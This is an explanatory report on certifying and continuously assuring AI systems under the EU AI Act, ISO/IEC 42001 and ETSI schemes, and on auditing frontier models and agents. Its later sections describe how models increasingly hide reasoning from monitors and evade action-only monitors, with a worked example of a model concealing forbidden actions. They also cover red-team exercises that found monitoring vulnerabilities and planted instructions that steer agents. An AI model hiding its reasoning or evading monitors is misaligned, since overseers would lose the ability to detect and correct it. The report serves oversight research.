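CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, applies the definition of a substantial modification to invented cases. In one, a retailer buys a tool that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this probably a substantial modification, but four smaller changes are harder to classify.

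| Change to the hiring tool | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Whether the assessed purpose was limited to entry-level jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Whether the assessment planned for retraining, and whether the results shift between groups of applicants |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Whether the assessment covered that range of settings |
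| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Whether the assessment planned for the replacement, and whether accuracy still meets the requirements |

Whether a change requires a new assessment therefore depends largely on what the vendor wrote in the first one. A broad first assessment costs more upfront but avoids some later ones. It also creates a loophole, because a vendor could describe future changes so loosely that hardly any would count as unforeseen.

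Another of the think tank's cases involves no substantial modification. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. A fourth helps to allocate beds. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan that the assessment covered, and its accuracy improves for elderly patients. But suppose a patient's estimated risk falls from 12% to 8%, and the ward system uses more sensitive alarms only above 10%. The ward system may now warn staff later about that patient, although nobody has changed it. The Act's test is applied to each system separately, so it can miss this effect.

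Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the think tank's project, and they would probably benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification. The project's cases are still useful because they identify real ambiguities, on which the Commission was preparing guidelines in June 2026.

The transitional rules also give providers a reason to avoid changes. If a type of system is already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, the provider can generally keep selling it without complying until its design changes significantly. A provider might therefore put off an update that would make the system safer.

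### Monitoring after release

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from the systems' use to find out whether they need to correct anything. The European Union has dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

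No monitoring result automatically changes a certificate. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, taking proportionality into account, unless the provider corrects the problem. According to *Article 44 certificates*, the body must give reasons for its decision, and an appeal procedure must be available.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

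Any company can seek a voluntary certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how they handle changes and incidents, but it does not certify a product.

The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors first review the organisation's documents and then check whether staff follow them. They return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which samples parts of the management system, and review the whole system before the certificate expires.

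Suppose the phone company passes a surveillance audit in May, when the auditors confirm that it has a procedure for testing new language models. In June it tests a new model under that procedure and installs it. If the new model leaks addresses in a way the tests did not cover, the company can keep its certificate as long as it follows its procedures for handling the problem. The certificate is evidence that the company is organised to find and correct leaks, but not that its assistant leaks in fewer than 0.5% of replies.

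### The living certificate

ETSI describes a third kind of certificate, the "living certificate", which depends on evidence from its continuous assessment cycle. The provider gives an accredited certification body direct access to its assessment reports and supporting data. The body's software reads them continuously and can update, renew or revoke the certificate.

The provider is liable for supplying the evidence continuously and for its integrity. The certification body is liable for running the automated assessment impartially and correctly under the certification scheme's rules.

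This division of liability does not cover poor measurement, a common source of error. Suppose the phone company accurately reports the results of a scanner that misses half of all leaks, and the certification body's software correctly compares them with the limit. Both have done what they are liable for, yet the certificate is wrong. The provider chooses the measurement and an outside auditor verifies or accepts it, but ETSI does not specify who is liable if both misjudge it.

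The AI Act also leaves little room for fully automated certification. Extending a certificate requires a reassessment, so automatic renewal based on monitoring data alone would probably not be enough. Automatic revocation would conflict with the duty to consider proportionality and corrective action. A living certificate could therefore work now as a voluntary scheme, or as a warning system for a notified body that makes the decisions itself.

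### Replacing certificates or supporting them

The best argument for replacing periodic certificates is that they remain valid after the systems they describe have changed. Chauvin and colleagues found about 0.86 suspected changes a year in each hosted language model they monitored. At that rate, the model behind a product would change more than three times on average during a four-year certificate, with only a 3% chance of no changes. Many of these changes would be harmless, but the certifier would not know which.

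Continuous testing would also reduce the need to classify changes. The same tests would run on every version, so a provider would no longer have to argue that an update was too small to matter. For systems that providers assess themselves, continuous evidence that an authority could inspect would be clearly better than a file that no outsider has to read before release. Singh's theorem about adversaries who wait for approval also supports continuous assurance.

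These arguments are strong for claims that software can measure often, such as a leak rate. They are weaker for requirements such as effective human oversight, which have no good metric. Evidence from live use does not exist before the first release, so someone has to decide from tests and documents whether to expose the public to the system.

A more modest proposal is to keep certificates and use continuous evidence to review them. A notified body could use the evidence to decide when to reassess a system, which parts to examine and whether to restrict its use. An accountable organisation would still make and explain these decisions. This approach fits the AI Act best, and aviation has long combined approval with reports on aircraft in service. However, a certifier could receive a daily report, ignore it until the next scheduled audit and still appear to supervise the system continuously.

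Brown further argues that continuous assurance depends on periodic assurance, because the software that monitors an AI system can itself be wrong. If a language model judges the phone company's replies, someone has to verify that it recognises leaks. A second unverified model cannot settle this, because it would need verifying too. Brown calls this the "bootstrapping problem" and concludes that the chain of checks has to end with an independent professional's review on a particular date.

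Brown proposes a "tiered assurance stack" with the AI system at the top, monitoring in the middle, and a professional review at the bottom. The review would cover the original claims and the monitoring, and would take place at set intervals and after any material change. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells such reviews.

The specification supports part of his argument. ETSI introduces its method as a replacement for periodic evaluations, but requires stakeholders to approve the metrics and limits before the automated cycle starts, and again after significant changes to the system, its data or its requirements. The cycle therefore cannot start without a judgement made on a particular date.

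However, the approval need not be independent. Brown points out that in third-party assessment, an outside auditor has to verify or formally accept the provider's scope and metrics. Self-assessment involves no outside auditor, so the specification does not guarantee the independent review he considers essential.

He expects these reviews to be infrequent, but that also depends on which changes count as significant. Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases in nineteen months under a single model name, about one every eight weeks. If each release required a three-week review, the system would be under review for more than a third of the time. ETSI does not define "significant", so providers face the same uncertainty as under the AI Act. A sensible rule would be to repeat the review when a change could affect the measurement. For example, the phone company would have to check its scanner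 again if a new model wrote phone numbers as words.

The bootstrapping argument shows that a monitor needs an outside check, but that check could be continuous. For example, an independent tester could plant personal data in the assistant's replies every week and count how many cases the scanner finds. A professional would still have to judge whether the planted cases resemble real leaks, but much of the checking could be routine.

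Together, these arguments support approving an AI system before release, collecting evidence continuously afterwards and giving a certifier the authority to act on that evidence. An outside party should check the monitoring at the start and whenever its measurements may have become unreliable.

### What automatic certificates leave unsettled

Buyers need to know whether a certificate is valid on a given day. A hospital can rely on a conventional certificate until the certifier announces a decision. But a living certificate for an imaging tool might lapse on Wednesday because of unusual data and become valid again on Friday. The contract would have to specify whether the hospital may use the tool on Thursday. It would also have to cover a broken data connection, and a scanner that turns out to have been faulty for months while the certificate appeared valid.

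**False revocations** could outnumber justified ones. Suppose a certificate depends on 20 independent checks a week, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing a sound system. Over a year of 1,040 checks, the chance of at least one false failure is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁴⁰ = 0.65

If 95 of 100 certified systems are sound, about 61 of them would wrongly lose their certificates in the year. Even if the checks caught all five unsound systems, only 5 of the 66 revocations would be justified. Statistical tests designed for repeated checks can reduce false revocations, but they detect unsound systems more slowly. Another solution is to have a person review each alarm within a fixed time, and to suspend the certificate immediately only where waiting could cause serious harm.

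Automated certification also complicates appeals. A provider can ask a human certifier to reconsider how it weighed the evidence, whereas automated software only compares a number with a limit the provider proposed. The provider might reasonably argue that the limit measured the legal requirement poorly, but the certifier would need people with the expertise to consider that argument. The specification has no appeal procedure and no rule on whether a certificate stays valid during an appeal.

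The certifier's independence is also harder to protect when the provider supplies all the data. A secure connection can prevent tampering in transit, but it cannot reveal what the provider left out. The certifier could instead choose which records to examine. Suppose the phone company numbers every conversation as it begins, and the certifier asks for 600 numbers at random. If the company has removed 1% of the records, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the 600 is missing. This works only if the company cannot change the numbering afterwards. The certifier could also send its own test questions to the live assistant.

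Financial ties also threaten certifiers' independence. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the EU system because private certifiers have contracts with the providers they assess. A continuous service could make certifiers more dependent on providers, since revoking a certificate might also end a steady income.

Finally, buyers may read too much into a green status. The table shows what each kind of approval can reasonably support.

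| Approval | Who makes the judgement | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act self-assessment | The provider | The provider claims that the system met the requirements when it was assessed |
| AI Act certificate | A notified body | An outside body found that the system met the requirements, and has not withdrawn that finding |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An accredited certification body | The organisation has a working system for managing AI within the stated scope |
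| Living certificate | A certification body's software, under approved rules | The latest measurements met the agreed limits |

A green light on a dashboard could also come from a provider's self-assessment, so a buyer should first ask who issued it. The buyer also needs to know which version of the system it covers, the date and size of the last sample, and when someone outside last checked the measuring tools. The status covers only the certified system, so in the hospital with four linked systems, all four could be green while the ward alarms warned staff too late.

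## Can continuous assurance work for frontier models and AI agents?

Continuous assurance can work for claims about what an AI agent is allowed to do, but it works much less well for claims about everything a frontier model might be able to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Outside evaluators have begun to examine such models from inside the companies that build them. However, their reviews can appear months after the period they cover, and the developer may decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

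### What is different about these systems

The model behind the phone company's assistant may also write software for a bank and answer a student's chemistry questions. The phone company needs evidence only about its own setting, but the developer cannot test every setting, because customers keep inventing new ones. Developers therefore often make claims about the worst that anyone could do with a model, such as using it to plan a cyberattack. If testers fail to get such help, the model may be safe, or their prompts may have been poor.

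New abilities also arrive between versions. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours. That was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, according to Understanding AI. A test that challenged the older model may be too easy for the newer one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so they can no longer measure how much better a new model is.

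Agents change even when their model stays the same. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes an agent as a changing arrangement of model, tools, data, authority, context and human oversight. If the phone company's assistant has ten tools, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and an eleventh tool doubles that number. Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send emails can email a record to a stranger.

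Dykstra also explains why companies can't supervise agents simply by treating them as employees. An employee who approves a change can answer for it later, but when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the company has assigned responsibility. Agents produce work faster than reviewers can read it. Outsiders can steer agents by planting instructions in documents the agents will read. People often admit when they are unsure, but a model tends to sound equally fluent whether or not its claims are well supported.

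The most capable systems may never reach a customer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models known publicly only by codenames such as "Model 4". Staff use such models to do research, so a fault could cause harm inside the company before any outsider knew the model existed, and a certificate tied to market release would come too late to prevent it.

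### Matching the checks to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose checking each element as often as its rate of change requires.

| Kind of check | What it covers | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Deep assessment | Slow-moving elements, such as governance and safety culture | Periodically |
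| Event-triggered review | Major changes, such as new releases and serious incidents | After each event |
| Automated monitoring | Fast-changing elements, such as how the model responds to other software and how engineers have configured it | Continuously |

Each finding would come with its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically if a key assumption failed. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model's filters block requests for help with weapons, on the assumption that every request passes through them. If engineers let a favoured customer bypass the filters, the finding lapses that day, even though the model and the filters work as before. This is close to Srivastava's rule for evidence that depends on a changed component, but it covers the whole company, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use, information security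 and how managers make safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much an audit can establish. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information and a wider view of the company's risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and acknowledge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

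They want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and limits, whereas ETSI lets the provider choose them. This matters more for frontier models and agents than for a sales-forecasting system, because the developer knows best which tests its model will pass.

The scheme's weak point is that there is no agreed rule for which changes to a frontier model should require renewed certification. New releases and serious incidents are clear cases for renewal. But a longer time limit for reasoning, a new tool or an extra week of training may matter more than a new version number, and developers make such changes often. The AI Act's "substantial modification" and ETSI's "significant" change leave the same question open for simpler systems.

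### What developers have undertaken to update

The closest thing to an answer is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk send the European AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and must update it when they have reason to think this justification no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include extra training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and the discovery that earlier tests were unreliable. If a developer deliberately makes a change that requires updating the report, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

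The code also requires signatories to update the report on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace the current one within a month. This combination of event and calendar triggers resembles the scheme of Brundage and colleagues. But the developer decides whether its own justification has failed, and the six-month limit covers only models on the market.

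Anthropic's own reporting also covers internal models. In its second risk report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, the company raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models act against their users' or developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a kind of filter, relevant to chemical and biological risks. A yearly audit might not have found the gap any sooner, but a weekly test that sent forbidden requests through the live system could have found it in days, if the testers had covered the right route.

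The fixed cut-off leaves gaps in coverage. The August report covers events only up to 15 July, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, and Anthropic completed at least two of its three unreleased models after that date. Reports that accompany public releases can fill such gaps, but not for a model the company never releases.

### Adding up evidence about agents

A large company may run hundreds of agents, too many for anyone to read a separate audit report on each. To address this, *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) borrows the idea of "posture" from cybersecurity, where it means a running view of whether an organisation's protections work. The framework links each legal duty to a claim, each claim to a risk and a control, and each control to evidence that an auditor can examine.

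For the phone company, the duty might be data protection, and the claim might be that the assistant discloses personal data only to the person it belongs to. One control is the account tool's login check, and the evidence is a log of the requests it refused. A reusable unit, which Lupo and colleagues call an AI Assurance Object, tests the control and scores the result as a success or a failure. The software then combines these results up a tree, from the claim to the system, the organisation and finally a group of organisations. The policy checklist is separate from the software that runs the tests, so a company could use the same software for Australian and European rules.

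Reducing every result to success or failure makes the tree easy to read, but it discards the information needed to judge how much confidence each result justifies. A leak test with 20 clean replies and one with 2,000 would both count as a success, although the first is compatible with a leak rate of 14% and the second only with a rate below about 0.15%. False alarms also add up across controls. If 40 controls each wrongly fail on 1% of days, a sound system would show at least one failure on about a third of days. A company could keep the sample size with each result and use the always-valid tests described earlier, but it would have to add both to the framework.

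Lupo and colleagues scored thirteen existing audit and assurance frameworks on how well their structure could support continuous checks, and found that these relied on documents and lacked automation and continuous monitoring. Their own framework reached Level 4, "posture-ready", on the same benchmark, but since they designed both, the score mainly confirms that the framework has the features they were looking for. They also mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. This showed that someone can break a guardrail down into claims, attach evidence and calculate a posture for a real product. It did not show how many failures the posture would catch, or whether the method would work for hundreds of agents that appear and disappear within minutes.

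Invalidation latency, one of the measures Dykstra proposes, would be a useful addition. It is in effect the time between a change that undermines a claim and when people stop relying on that claim. The phone company could measure it by secretly giving a test agent an unapproved tool and timing how long the dashboard stays green. By this measure, Anthropic's unnoticed classifier gap had a latency of eleven months. Levy and Berger's auditor checks whether agents built by employees are ready for use, and a similar drill would test whether it detects when an agent is no longer ready.

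### What an evaluator with internal access could establish

METR's November 2026 reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can learn inside a frontier developer. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of the speedup came from using AI in research. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and held about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

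Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index of many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

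METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the published version of a report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether a conclusion depended on what was missing. METR conceded that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

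Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable but doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could receive a redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full one.

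Internal access let METR compare Anthropic's private August risk report with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

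METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. If the pace of progress had really doubled, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven or eight months. An early warning is of limited use when it is confirmed that late.

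The terms of access also vary between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Earlier in the year, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. That was closer to testing than to reading records, but it covered only one month. Each of these reviews was one-time assurance with unusually good access.

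Making the reviews continuous would require standing access. Anthropic took a step towards this in October by granting METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it model access and usage credits, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access still has a reason to avoid offending it.

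### Models that are harder to monitor

Much of the evidence about agents comes from watching them work. Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and a second model can scan this text for problems. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this is becoming less dependable because frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what the written reasoning reveals when asked to. Monitors that see only an agent's actions have also become easier to evade in tests, and no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Hidden reasoning makes it harder to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. An earlier UK AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and treated these three activities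 as parts of the same task.

A monitor can become less effective without anyone changing it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the forbidden actions that testers stage with the current model. If 600 real tasks pass without a flag, the rate of forbidden actions is below about 0.6% (3 ÷ 600 ÷ 0.9). The company then installs a new model that hides forbidden actions better, so the monitor catches only 45%. Another 600 tasks without a flag now support only a rate below about 1.1%, but the dashboard looks the same. The company can detect this change only by staging forbidden actions again with the new model. A model update should therefore cancel the monitor's qualification as well as the model's test results, as DO-330 requires when an engineer changes a software tool.

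Such challenge tests find weaknesses. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found a number of vulnerabilities. Both companies had opened their systems to outsiders, so weaknesses are probably at least as common at companies that haven't.

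### Can evidence keep pace with releases?

There is a strong case that continuous assurance can't work for frontier models and AI agents. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an agent does something seriously wrong in fewer than 0.5% of long programming tasks. The developer needs 598 tasks without such a failure. If each task would take a person 12 hours, and checking the agent's work takes a tenth as long, the checking alone takes about 720 hours, which is 18 weeks for one reviewer or two weeks for a team of nine. The work doubles if the next model handles tasks twice as long. It also starts again after every important change, including the new tools and permissions that Lupo and colleagues expect agents to acquire. At twice the earlier speed of development, a six-month reporting cycle covers as much progress as a year used to.

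Slower releases would give evaluators more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow the pace of improvement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. But delaying public release does not help with models already in use inside the company, so the developer would have to finish its checks before most staff begin using a model. METR already treats that date as important, placing unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. A pause also improves assurance only if someone uses it to collect evidence.

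Automated evaluation is the best method for behaviour that software can check. A developer can run thousands of staged attacks on every version overnight, and customers can run their own tests to catch a provider's unannounced updates. Automation helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test, or with tests that every new model passes. If an AI judge comes from the same developer as the agent it evaluates, the two may share a blind spot that more tests would not reveal.

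Narrower claims tend to stay valid longer. A company with a well-tested server-side limit on refunds, like the one in Srivastava's example, can keep its claim about excessive refunds when it replaces the model, provided the agent has no other way to pay. The same approach works for many business agents, because engineers can put the most dangerous actions behind a control that doesn't depend on the model. A living certificate would also be more practical for such a claim than for the agent's behaviour in general, because the control changes rarely and software can test it daily.

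However, narrow claims don't answer the main question about frontier models. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon gains little from evidence that the developer's filters worked last week, especially if thieves could copy the model and run it without them. Answering that question takes deep access, skilled evaluators, time, and an organisation that can hold back the model while the evaluators work. The phone company can reasonably start with permissions, but its supplier can't avoid the broader question. So far, reviews have answered it only for models that the developer had already begun to replace.
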